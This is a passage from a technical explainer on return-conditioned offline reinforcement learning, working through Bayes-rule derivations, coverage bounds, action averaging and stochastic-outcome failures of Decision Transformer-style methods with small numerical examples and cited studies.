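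$$P_\beta(a, g \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, P_\beta(g \mid s, a) = P_\beta(g \mid s)\, P_\beta(a \mid s, g)$$

Dividing by $P_\beta(g \mid s)$ gives the ideal return-conditioned policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule. The policy starts from the behaviour policy's probability for the action. It raises that probability if the requested return is more common after the action than it is in the state overall, and lowers it if the return is less common. The example gives these numbers:

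| State and target | Action | Behaviour probability | Chance of target after the action | Chance of target in the state | Policy's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start, 10 | stop | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Start, 10 | go on | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Second, 10 | A | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second, 10 | B | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Second, 10 | C | 0 | unknown | 1/4 | 0 |
| Start, 5 | stop | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
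| Start, 5 | go on | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Nobody took C, so the data cannot be used to estimate its chance of earning 10. But that chance is between 0 and 1, and the formula multiplies it by zero, so the result is zero whatever C's true payoff. The same holds for any action that the behaviour policy never takes and for any return that occurs in the state.

In Q-learning's maximum, by contrast, the unknown number for C has no upper limit and no such weight.

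The argument holds for a minimum return as well as an exact one. Schmidhuber also suggested commands of the form "more than this much". If the request is for at least 5, six episodes qualify, four that stop and two that go on, so the ideal policy stops two thirds of the time. It still never takes C, because C never occurs in the data.

The argument also does not depend on a transformer. Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* that such methods are less prone to choosing unseen actions because the states and actions along the whole trajectory keep the policy close to the data. That may help in practice, but the derivation gives the same zero for a policy that uses the current state without the history. If the policy uses history, the formula still applies, with $s$ standing for the state and the recent past together.

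Averaging the ideal policy over all the returns that the behaviour policy earns in a state gives back the behaviour policy exactly:

$$\sum_g P_\beta(g \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)$$

Return conditioning, then, adds no new behaviour. It sorts the existing behaviour by result and lets the user pick a part of it.

This protection does not extend to rare actions. If the behaviour policy took an action once in a thousand visits to a state, and a return of 10 followed only that action, a policy with a target of 10 would take it every time. That is a mistake if the single success was luck, though it is right if the payoff is fixed.

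### Value information without a value for C

Return conditioning does not do without value information. The term $P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$ is the distribution of returns after an action, and the behaviour policy's Q function is its average:

$$Q^{\pi_\beta}(s,a) = \sum_g g\, P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$$

For "go on", the return is 4 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, so its average is 5.5, as before. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, estimates this same distribution.

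A network that has learned the ideal policy has therefore learned something about which actions lead to which returns, but only as a comparison between actions in the data. Neither training nor using the network requires a value for C. The comparison also differs from a comparison of Q values. Under the behaviour policy, "go on" has a higher average return than stopping, 5.5 against 5. With a target of 10, the ideal policy chooses "go on" because a quarter of the episodes that go on earn 10 and none of those that stop do.

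### Where the guarantee ends

Only the ideal policy is guaranteed to give C zero probability. Its formula would divide by zero if the requested return never occurs in the data for a given state. Rawat calls such a request an extrapolation. The policy may also reach states that are not in the data, as a behavior-cloned policy may.

Even with familiar states and returns, a network only approximates the formula. If it outputs probabilities for a list of buttons, it usually gives every button at least a tiny probability, including buttons that nobody pressed. This is a much smaller problem than a false value of 15, because training lowers the probability of unrecorded buttons. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), which uses a later version of the method for Atari games, also removes the least likely actions before sampling.

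Continuous actions bring a more serious problem. For these, the Decision Transformer outputs a single action, and training minimises the squared difference between it and the recorded one. Suppose a robot must get round an obstacle by choosing a steering angle between −1 (hard left) and +1 (hard right). Half the trajectories steer −1, half steer +1, and all of them earn 10. If the network outputs $p$, its average squared error is

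$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)^2 = p^2 + 1$$

which is smallest at $p = 0$. The trained robot drives straight into the obstacle, although no trajectory does so. It has chosen an unseen action without any value estimate, and a target of 10 does nothing to stop it.

The formula correctly gives probability 1/2 to each side and 0 to the middle. The error comes from using a network that can output only one action for each input, because squared error then averages the two steering angles into the middle one. Schmidhuber describes a similar choice in a video game, where two equally long paths lead around an obstacle. His network has a separate output for each action, so squared error trains the outputs for "left" and "right" toward 0.5 each, which are the correct probabilities.

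Averaging recorded actions is a well-known problem in behaviour cloning. In a test with two groups of recorded actions, *Behavior Transformers* (2022) shows that a clone trained with squared error outputs 0, which lies between the groups. Having the network output a bell curve instead of a single action does not fix this, because the learned centre of the curve is still the average of the recorded actions, as *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) notes. *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that fitting a bell curve with the same width in every direction reduces to the Decision Transformer's squared error. In practice, a finite network may settle on one of the groups instead of the average, according to *Diffusion-2BC* (2026).

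Conditioning on the return reduces the problem when the groups of actions earn different amounts. If steering left earned 10 and steering right earned 8, a target of 10 would select only the examples of steering left. The Decision Transformer also sees recent steps, which may help. Chen and colleagues suggest that this history lets the network identify which of several policies produced a trajectory. If so, it would not have to average over all of them. Averaging is also probably harmless when the recorded actions in a state lie close together, because the average is then close to all of them.

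In *DRIVE*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the problem in records of automated bidding for online ads. High and low bids can both work in similar market conditions, but a Decision Transformer trained with squared error tends to bid in between, which is too low to win auctions and too high to control costs. They replaced the single output with a mixture of bell curves, which can have several peaks. Their system samples candidate bids from this mixture, adds recorded bids from similar situations, and uses a learned value function to pick one.

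That last step brings back optimisation against a learned value. This is less risky than in ordinary Q-learning, because the system compares only a short list of candidates that should be close to recorded bids. But if the learned value of one candidate is wrongly high, the system could still choose that bid.

Actions with several parts raise a related difficulty. If the records contain (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), a model that samples each part separately will sometimes produce (−1, +1), a combination that does not occur in the data. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* calls the result "uncoordinated" behaviour. How well a return-conditioned policy avoids unseen actions therefore depends on how well its output can represent the recorded ones.

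### Generating the target return

So far the user has had to choose the target return, which requires some idea of what a good return is. In most experiments, Chen and colleagues set it by hand, guided by the best return in the dataset or an expert's score. The alternative is to train the model to predict returns as well as actions, then pick a high return from its predictions.

Kumar, Peng and Levine had already supplied the theory. They looked for the trajectory distribution with the highest expected return that stays close to the data, and found that the solution splits into two parts. Let $Z$ be the return of a trajectory $\tau$, let $\mu$ be the policy that collected the data, and let $\lambda$ set how far the solution may move away from it. Then

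$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau \mid Z) \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\lambda}$$

The trajectories that go with each return stay as they are in the data, so all the improvement comes from choosing high returns more often. The exponential multiplies each return's probability, so a return with zero probability in the data keeps zero probability.

The Decision Transformer paper includes an example in which the task is to find the shortest path to a goal in a random network of 20 points. Each step before reaching the goal gives a reward of −1, so a path of $k$ steps has a return of $-k$. The training data is 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with no expert demonstrations. The model learns to predict the return-to-go at each point. To pick a target return, the program multiplies the predicted probability of each path length $k$ by $(11 - k)^{10}$, which weights a two-step path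 59,049 times as heavily as an eight-step path. The resulting paths were far shorter than the random walks and nearly as short as the best possible ones.

Lee and colleagues used the same idea to train a single model on 41 Atari games. Their data came from the whole training history of other game-playing agents, from beginners to experts, and a fixed target would be awkward because a good score differs from game to game. They changed the order of the inputs so that the model sees the screen first, then predicts a return, and then predicts an action given that return. At every step, the program draws a return from the distribution

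$$P(R \mid s)\; e^{\,\kappa (R - R_{\text{low}})/(R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}})}$$

rescaled to add up to 1. The constant $\kappa$ is 10, and the returns run from −20 to 100. Because the program generates a new target at every step, it does not have to subtract rewards from an old one. Drawing 128 returns from the model's own predictions and using the highest worked about as well, and avoided having to set $\kappa$.

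In the twelve episodes, returns run from 0 to 10, and the formula multiplies the probability of each return $R$ by $e^R$. The probability of a target of 10 rises from 17 per cent to 98 per cent in the start state, and from 25 per cent to more than 99 per cent in the second state. The policy's average return is about 9.89. With $\kappa = 0$, the targets would follow the data, and the policy would be a plain clone with an average return of 5.33. Lee and colleagues made roughly this comparison, and their model beat a clone with the same type of network in 31 of the 41 games.

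Generating the target return weakens the conjecture that return conditioning works because it does not optimise against a learned function. The model's predicted returns are a learned function, and the exponential factor favours the highest ones even when they are wrong. On the Atari scale, it multiplies the odds of a return of 100 against a return of −20 by about 22,000. Suppose a state always leads to −20, but the model wrongly gives a return of 100 a probability of one in 10,000. The program would then set 100 as its target about 69 per cent of the time, unless it first discarded such unlikely returns.

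Unlike the false value of 15 for C, this error concerns a return, not an action, and it does not directly favour any unseen action. But it leaves the policy conditioned on a return that does not appear in the data for that state.

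## When the requested return is rare or absent in the data

Suppose a user asks the twelve-episode policy for a return of 15. No episode earned 15, so the Bayes formula from the previous section gives

$$\pi(\text{go on} \mid \text{start}, 15) = \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{0}{0}$$

and the same 0/0 for stopping. The formula was safe for action C because it multiplied C's unknown payoff by zero. It gives no such protection against a return that nobody earned, because the probability of that return is in the denominator.

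A trained network still outputs an action when the target return is 15. Training used only returns of 4, 5 and 10, so two networks that fit the data equally well can choose different actions at 15. If the network treats 15 like 10, the policy goes on, takes B and earns 10. If it ignores the target, the policy acts like behavior cloning and earns 5.33 on average. Lower targets can have the same problem. The data has no records for a target of 7, and it has records for a target of 5 in the start state but not in the second.

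With continuous actions, requesting a return that is rare or absent in the data can also lead the network to output unseen actions. Suppose a robot's motor force was 0.2 in the episodes with a return of 4 and 0.8 in those with a return of 10. A network that has learned a straight line through those two points outputs 1.3 for a target return of 15, although no episode contains a force above 0.8.

### Return coverage

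In their 2022 paper on return conditioning, Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave a name to the condition that rules this out. Let $f(s)$ be the return that the policy requests in state $s$. Return coverage is the probability that the behaviour policy earns that return from $s$, and the theory needs it to be at least some positive number $\alpha_f$:

$$P_\beta(g = f(s) \mid s) \ge \alpha_f \quad \text{for all } s$$

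For a target of 10, the coverage is 1/6 in the start state and 1/4 in the second state, so $\alpha_f$ is 1/6. For a target of 15, $\alpha_f$ is zero.

The behaviour policy determines which returns are covered, but the learner has only a finite sample of that policy's episodes, so a return the policy rarely earns may be absent from the dataset. If one episode in a thousand earns the requested return, a dataset of 500 episodes has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

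Theorem 2 of the paper puts a price on low coverage. It compares the trained policy $\hat\pi_f$ with the ideal policy $\pi_f$ that the Bayes formula describes:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le H^2 \times \frac{C_f}{\alpha_f} \times \sqrt{2L}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. $L$ is the supervised error, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the network's action probabilities are from the ideal ones, averaged over the states and returns in the data. The square root comes from converting this divergence into a difference between probabilities.

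The factor $H^2$ appears for the same reason as in the behaviour cloning bound, where one early mistake can spoil the rest of the episode.

$C_f$ measures state mismatch as the largest ratio between how often the ideal policy visits a state and how often the behaviour policy does. With a target of 10, the ideal policy always reaches the second state and the behaviour policy reaches it two thirds of the time, so $C_f$ is 1.5. The network may be much worse than average in states that contribute little to $L$.

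The division by $\alpha_f$ has a similar explanation. $L$ averages over every return in the data, but the user requests only one. If only one record in a million has that return, the network could be completely wrong for that return with hardly any effect on $L$.

With the example's numbers, the factor in front of the square root is 1.5 × 6 × 4 = 36. A supervised error of only 0.0001 then gives a bound on the loss of about 0.51, which is 5.1 in the example's units, where the best return is 10. This is a worst case, and the real loss would almost certainly be far smaller. If $\alpha_f$ were one in a million, the bound would be about 85,000 instead of 0.51 and would guarantee nothing.

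The theorem doesn't establish whether the ideal policy is any good. In a deterministic problem, the policy is optimal if the user requests the best possible return and the data covers that return.

The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about 16 times as many. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare this with published bounds for a value-based method, whose practical version improves even more slowly, with the fifth root. But the value-based bounds don't contain the term $1/\alpha_f$, which can be very large.

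### One useful trajectory in 20 billion

A small deterministic problem in the same paper shows how enormous it is. The first choice leads to either a good state or a mediocre one, and the behaviour policy picks each 50% of the time. In the good state, the right action earns 1, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the mediocre state, the right action earns 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it 50% of the time.

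Earning a total of $k$ in the good state takes $k$ right choices, which has a probability proportional to $0.1^k$. In the mediocre state it takes $2k$ right choices, which has a probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. A return of 5 is therefore about 98 times as common after the mediocre first choice, and a policy with a target of 5 makes that choice about 99 per cent of the time. The formula is working correctly here, since most of the episodes that earned 5 began with that choice.

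Other whole-number targets below $H/2$ lead to the same mistake. Only a return above $H/2$ points to the good state, because the mediocre state can't pay that much, and the probability of such a return is at most

$$0.5 \times 0.1^{H/2}$$

For an episode of 20 steps, this is one trajectory in 20 billion. For 40 steps it is one in 200 billion billion. (A target of 0 does favour the good state, because the behaviour policy so often earns nothing there, but the resulting policy does worse than the behaviour policy.)

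Q-learning doesn't need a trajectory like that. About one trajectory in twenty enters the good state, immediately takes the right action and receives a reward of 1. Backups can then add up the value of repeating that action, as long as the learner treats the good state as the same state at every step. Filtered behaviour cloning has the same problem as return conditioning, because its cutoff would have to keep only the top one in 20 billion trajectories.

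### The ring of fire

Neural networks can generalise from one return to another, which the worst-case bound ignores. To find out whether that rescues them, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a simple navigation task in which a point moves around a flat surface with a goal region in the centre. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right, recorded as 100 trajectories of 400 steps. They scored it with three reward functions:

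- Under the dense reward, the point earns 1 inside the goal, and less the further away it is.
- Under the sparse reward, it earns 1 inside the goal and 0 everywhere else.
- The "ring of fire" reward is the sparse one with a surrounding ring where each step costs 1.

The ring covers more area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal will probably spend longer in the ring and finish with a negative total. High returns are therefore least common under this reward, even though the point moves the same way under the others.

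The experiments tested two return-conditioned methods, the Decision Transformer and RvS, a 2021 method by Emmons and co-authors that uses a plain network whose only inputs are the current state and the average reward per remaining step. Under the ring-of-fire reward, neither achieved a positive return. Both also struggled with the sparse reward, though less badly, because any trajectory with a positive return must at least have reached the goal. Under the dense reward they did well, but not as well as implicit Q-learning, which learns values from recorded actions only.

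Bad luck in choosing targets is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tried 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the dataset's highest return for RvS and several fixed targets for the Decision Transformer, then reported the best result. What changed between the three experiments was how much a trajectory's return revealed about where the goal was. (The dense reward didn't suit every value-based method either. TD3+BC, an actor-critic method with a cloning term, was unstable in places because the data did not cover the whole surface.)

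### Scores above the dataset's best

There is also some evidence that return-conditioned policies can achieve higher returns than any in their training data. Chen and colleagues gave the Decision Transformer a wide range of target returns and found a strong correlation between requested and achieved returns on every task. On the Atari game Seaquest, they reported returns above the highest in the dataset.

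They requested a return of 1,450, about five times the dataset's maximum, which implies a maximum near 290. The policy scored 1,129 on average.

A clone with the same network and no return input scored 969, so most of the excess over 290, which looks like extrapolation, did not depend on the requested return. The pattern is clearer in the game Qbert, where the request was 2,500, again about five times the maximum. The Decision Transformer scored 2,216 and the clone scored 2,464.

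The maximum may also be on a different scale from the scores. Atari learners often clip each reward to between −1 and 1, and if the recorded returns used clipped rewards, they would be much lower than the game scores. Either way, the Seaquest result is weak evidence that asking for an unseen return produces one. Random play scores 68 on Seaquest and a professional player scores 42,055, so all of these policies were poor in absolute terms.

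### Training for requests the data cannot meet

People often request a higher return than any in the data, because the best recorded episode may earn far less than an expert could. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) studied this case in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, many of them from simulated robots. D4RL scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

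On a dataset of mostly low returns from Walker2d, a two-legged robot, RvS's return rose with the target up to about the best recorded return, then fell sharply as the target rose further. With better data, RvS handled high targets. The Decision Transformer stayed stable on all three Walker2d datasets.

Decision Transformer stays stable when the requested return is outside the range of the data, at least partly because it makes little use of the request. It receives the return as a separate item in its input, which a transformer can learn to give little weight. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues merged each return with the state at the same step, so that the network could not skip it. Achieved returns then depended strongly on the target, and performance fell quickly once the target left the range of the data.

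Their remedy, ConserWeightive behavioural cloning, has two parts. The first samples high-return trajectories more often during training. They sort trajectories into bins by return and draw bin $b$ with probability proportional to

$$\frac{p_b}{p_b + \lambda}\; e^{-|\bar r_b - r^*|/\kappa}$$

where $p_b$ is the bin's share of the trajectories, $\bar r_b$ is its average return and $r^*$ is the best return in the dataset. In the twelve-episode example, with one bin for each return, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 3$, the episodes that earned 10 rise from 17 per cent of the training sample to 75 per cent.

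Weighting episodes by their return doesn't change the ideal policy in the start state, because episodes with the same return get the same weight and the weights cancel. It makes the network fit high returns more accurately, which addresses the $1/\alpha_f$ term in Theorem 2. It doesn't add data for returns that are absent from the dataset.

The second part deals with returns that are absent from the data. Nguyen and colleagues take trajectories from the top 5 per cent, raise their returns-to-go by a random amount to at least the dataset's best return, and train the network to output the recorded actions for these false labels too. In the example, the episodes that go on and take B have a return of 10, and they would be relabelled with, say, 13 or 17. A user who asks for 15 would then get 10.

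This training is a counterpart to value pessimism, in which a learner deliberately lowers its estimates for doubtful actions. It uses no value estimates and instead ties doubtful requests to actions that are known to have worked. Applying the same training to the top half of the dataset, or to all of it, gave poor results on the low-quality data, because high requests then led to the actions of mediocre episodes.

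With the expert's return as the target throughout, the average score over nine datasets rose from 64.6 to 76.5 for RvS and from 66.7 to 71.9 for the Decision Transformer. The largest gains came from restoring performance that had collapsed. On one HalfCheetah dataset, RvS rose from 16.2 to 42.2, about the same score as plain behavioral cloning. Sampling high returns more often did not by itself prevent the collapse.

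A simpler fix is to cap the requested return at the highest return in the dataset. RvS performed best with a target of 0.8 times that maximum on one Walker2d dataset and 1.0 times on two others, so a user would have to tune the target by running the policy, which the offline setting rules out.

Nguyen and colleagues also report Atari scores far above the best in the dataset on Qbert and Seaquest, and conclude that their training doesn't prevent extrapolation. But the plain clone scored almost as high on Qbert and higher on Seaquest, so the same doubt applies.

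### How closely results follow requests

Some users want a particular return, not the highest one. A game designer, for example, may need opponents of several skill levels. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured how closely the Decision Transformer matches the requested return on data from a simulated four-legged robot. The model earned much more than requested at every target.

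"Return-Aligned Decision Transformer" traces the gap between requested and achieved returns to attention, the step in which a transformer takes a weighted average of its inputs. The weights must add up to 1, and in the first layer nearly all of the weight went to states, leaving very little for returns. The redesigned network has a separate attention step for returns, so the weight on states no longer reduces the weight on returns. The paper reports that this cut the average gap by 54.9 per cent on simulated robots and 34.4 per cent on Atari.

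Other work reduces the return input instead of strengthening it. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that the difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward the agent has already received (*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, 2026). Under standard assumptions, the history of observations and actions makes those past rewards redundant, so the network needs only the latest return-to-go. Their network applies it directly to the final output and scores higher than the original Decision Transformer.

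*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a finer test. Yang and Zhang raised the target in steps of 100 from a random policy's return to an expert's, which gave at least 32 targets per dataset, compared with the 7 that Tanaka and colleagues used. They ran 30 episodes per target and calculated the root-mean-square gap, in D4RL points, between requested and achieved scores.

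| Method | How it uses the return or a Q function | Average gap over nine datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer | return as one input among many | 21.4 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | separate attention to returns | 18.6 |
| QT | pushes actions towards high Q values | 34.2 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Q function checks the order of actions | 9.0 |

The redesigned attention now helps by only about 13 per cent. QT, a transformer that also maximises a learned Q function, has the largest gap in the table because it tends to favour high returns regardless of the return requested.

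On the HalfCheetah data from a medium-skilled policy, the Decision Transformer's gap was 29.2. A policy that ignored every target and always scored 42.6, the Decision Transformer's usual score there, would have a gap of about 29.8, so the Decision Transformer was hardly responding to its targets. But more than half of the targets were above 42.6, and a policy that followed every request up to that level and then stayed there would still have a gap of about 25. On such datasets, much of the gap comes from requesting returns that the data can't support.

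This also helps explain the conflict with Chen and colleagues, who saw an almost perfect match between requested and achieved returns on HalfCheetah. Their test used a different dataset, and the match may depend on which returns a researcher requests.

### Using a Q function to check the request

Yang and Zhang's Q-ALIGN DT adds a learned Q function to a Decision Transformer. For each training example, the network predicts one action for the recorded return and another for a return shifted up or down by a random amount. A penalty applies only when the higher return leads to the action with the lower Q value, and it trains the network to correct that order.

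In one variant, training kept rewarding a larger difference even when the order was correct, and the score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker2d. Ordinary Q-learning had problems for the same reason, because it kept pushing the policy toward higher learned values without a stopping point.

Consider the false value of 15 for action C. If the network outputs B for a requested return of 15, the penalty does not push the policy towards C, because B's value is no lower than that of the action for a request of 10. If the network outputs A, the order is wrong, and the penalty could push the policy towards either B or C. The supervised part of the training works against the push towards C by rewarding recorded actions.

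The method brings back bootstrapping, because the Q function's targets use the value of the policy's own next action for a raised return. Larger raises generally improved the scores, but Yang and Zhang keep them moderate because very large ones can take the policy outside the data and destabilise training. Freezing the Q function after an initial training stage made the average gap two to three times as large.

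As the requested return grows without limit, the policy provably picks the action with the highest Q value, assuming the dataset contains every action in every state. Under that assumption, this is a sensible way to handle an impossible request, but when some actions are missing from the data, it could bring back the original problem.

In another test, adding random noise to the Q function's training targets reduced performance by only a few points. This is somewhat reassuring, but noise that averages out is a milder problem than consistently overestimating the value of the same unseen action.

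On the medium HalfCheetah data, Q-ALIGN DT reduced the gap to 12.4, and its best score was 65.3. A policy that followed requests perfectly up to 65.3 but could not exceed that score would have a gap of about 11.8. This comparison suggests that Q-ALIGN DT follows feasible requests very well and that much of its improvement comes from reaching higher returns. On two of the three Hopper datasets, the method of Tanaka and colleagues still had the smaller gap.

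Doctor, the system in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a Q function only when the policy acts. It generates candidate actions for several targets near the requested one, then takes the candidate whose Q value is closest to the request. The Q function is trained only on recorded actions. The paper bounds the error in terms of how close the best candidate comes to the target and how accurate the Q function is. When the researchers removed many high-return episodes from the training data, Doctor still followed targets more closely than the return-conditioned models it was compared with.

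Matching a target is safer than maximising when the request is reasonable. With a target of 10, Doctor's rule would choose B over C, because C's false value of 15 is further from 10 than B's value. With a target of 15, it would choose C if C were among the candidates.

### A false value and an unsupported request

A false value, such as the 15 for C, does its damage during training, so correcting it requires retraining.

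An unsupported request does not change the network's weights, so a user who gets a poor result with a target of 15 can ask for 10 and earn 10 without retraining. Such a request is also easier to spot, at least in the start state, where the user can compare it with the returns in the dataset. This gets harder later in an episode, because the remaining target depends on the rewards so far and can drift to a value with no records in the dataset.

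A return-conditioned policy does not favor overestimated actions as Q-learning's maximum does, so when the requested return is impossible, it may act well, badly or roughly as a behavior-cloned policy would. The problem comes instead from users requesting high returns, which usually have the fewest records in the data.

Lowering the requested return helps only if some well-covered return leads to good behaviour. In the deterministic problem above, every return that a realistic dataset supports leads to the mediocre state or to earning nothing, while the information needed to do better is spread across many trajectories.

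## Random outcomes: when a high return was luck

Every reward in the twelve-episode example is fixed, so a single record of B is enough to show that B yields 10. When outcomes are random, the same action in the same state can lead to different returns, so a recorded return depends on both the action and luck. A return-conditioned policy that repeats an action with a high recorded return may therefore get a lower one.

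Two one-step problems from the 2022 paper by Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the problem. In the first, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy takes each half the time. In the second, action X gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and action Y gives 1 with probability 0.1, but the behaviour policy takes X only 10 per cent of the time. The last column shows the result of the Bayes formula for a target return of 1.

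| Problem | Action | How often taken | Chance of a return of 1 | Average return | Policy's probability, target 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Sure 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First | Gamble | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second | X | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

### The sure reward and the gamble

Only the gamble can give a return of 1, so a policy with a target of 1 always gambles and gets 0.1 on average. Plain behaviour cloning would average 0.5, and the sure action gives 0.9.

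In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) trace the failure to the examples that the policy imitates. Selecting only the episodes that earned 1 removes all the losses, so the gamble wins every time in the episodes that remain. No policy could produce such a set of episodes in the real environment, so they are not valid demonstrations of how to earn 1.

The policy has still done what the user asked, because the sure action never returns exactly 1 and only the gamble can. The mistake is in the request, since a target of 0.9 would select the sure action every time. But users usually request the best return in the dataset, which leads to the gamble. Generating the target doesn't fully solve this either. With $\kappa = 10$ and returns from 0 to 1, the exponential rule of Lee and colleagues would set the target to 1 about 21 per cent of the time.

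Conditioning on a minimum return has the same weakness as conditioning on an exact one. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) simulated a choice among 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them have an average reward of 0.5, with most outcomes near 0 or 1, and the last has an average of 0.9 with little variation. Imitating only the choices whose reward exceeded a threshold worked well when the threshold was moderately high. At higher thresholds, the volatile actions exceeded the threshold more often than the reliable one, and the resulting policy did worse than the original random choice.

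### Two actions with equally many wins

In the second problem, suppose the dataset has 1,000 episodes that match the probabilities exactly. X occurs in 100 of them and wins 90 times. Y occurs in 900 and also wins 90 times. Half of the winning episodes therefore contain X, so a policy that imitates them takes X half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while always taking X would earn 0.9.

Changing the target return doesn't help, because the only possible returns are 0 and 1, and a target of 0 gives an average return of about 0.11. The Bayes formula multiplies an action's success rate by how often the behaviour policy took it. X succeeds nine times as often as Y but was taken one-ninth as often, so the two actions are equally likely given a return of 1.

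Conditioning on success is still a big improvement here, raising the success rate from the behaviour policy's 0.18 to 0.5. Russo proved that it never lowers the true success rate, provided that the policy matches the Bayes formula exactly and that "success" is what the user wants. The relative gain in each state, measured by the behaviour policy's values, equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by their squared mean. Here the variance is 0.0576 and the mean is 0.18, so the gain is 0.0576 / 0.0324 ≈ 1.78, which matches the rise to 0.5.

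Conditioning on success improves a policy very little when its actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and the policy takes each half the time. Conditioning on success raises the overall success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1 per cent of the gap to the best action. This failure is at least easy to detect, because the policy also barely changes.

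The gamble doesn't contradict the theorem, because the user there doesn't want a return of exactly 1. Russo also describes a definition of success that does match the average return. It scales returns to between 0 and 1, then marks each episode as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. In the first problem, a policy conditioned on this kind of success would take the sure action 90 per cent of the time and earn an average return of 0.82.

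### Averaging before choosing

A Q function averages the outcomes of each action. In both problems, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so a policy that takes the action with the higher average always chooses the better one. How often the behaviour policy took an action affects how accurately its average is estimated, but not the true average.

An average over few records still depends on luck, as with the rare dead end earlier. If the gamble occurs only once in the data, its estimated value has a one in ten chance of being 1, which is higher than the sure action's value.

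Averaging over random outcomes doesn't correct false value estimates for unseen actions, so the difficulty is to average without taking a maximum over those actions.

### When the theorem guarantees nothing

Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper limits how far the ideal return-conditioned policy can fall short of the request. It assumes return coverage of at least $\alpha_f$ for the request $f(s_1)$ in every starting state, and that the program subtracts each reward from the target. It also assumes near-determinism, which means that each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and that the chance of anything else is at most $\epsilon$. Then

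$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

with the same symbols and the same limits on rewards as in Theorem 2. The starting state may be random. For a suitably chosen target, a corollary gives almost the same bound on the loss compared with the best possible policy, with 3 in place of 2.

In the first problem, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha_f$ is 0.05, because one episode in twenty earns 1. The bound is 0.1 × (20 + 2) = 2.2. A policy can fall short of a target of 1 by at most 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. In the second problem, $\alpha_f$ is 0.18 and the bound is about 0.76, which guarantees a return of at least 0.24, while the actual return is 0.5.

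Longer episodes make the requirement stricter. The return can't exceed $H$, so the bound is useful only if $\epsilon(1/\alpha_f + 2)H$ is less than 1. If a tenth of the episodes earn the requested return, $\epsilon$ must be below 1/240 for a 20-step episode and below 1/12,000 for a 1,000-step episode.

A small $\epsilon$ isn't enough, because when luck is rarer, lucky returns are rarer in the data too. Suppose the gamble wins once in a thousand tries and the sure action returns 0.999. The problem is then almost deterministic, but $\alpha_f$ has fallen to 0.0005 and the bound is still about 2. The policy with a target of 1 still gambles, and its average return is 0.001.

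More data doesn't fix this. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits the gap between a Decision Transformer's target return and the return it achieves into a sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a bias, which grows with the randomness of the environment and doesn't shrink with more data. Paster and colleagues saw this on a version of the number puzzle 2048, where a return-conditioned policy did no better when trained on all 5 million steps of their dataset than on 5 per cent of them.

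Luck may do little harm in a short problem with good data. In Rawat's simulated pricing problem, which has 20 steps, the Decision Transformer and RvS reached 96.3 and 97.0 per cent of the best possible value on near-optimal data, about the same as behaviour cloning. When the recorded prices were mostly random, both fell to 86 per cent, while behaviour cloning stayed above 95. Rawat attributes the fall to a lack of data near the requested return, so the fall is better evidence about coverage than about luck.

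### Training again on new episodes

An online learner could collect new episodes with the conditioned policy and train on those. For a single definition of success, Russo's result implies that no round of this makes the policy worse. In the second problem, the probability of X would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.9, then about 0.99. An offline learner can't collect these episodes. Upside-down reinforcement learning lacks this guarantee because it trains one policy for many different requests.

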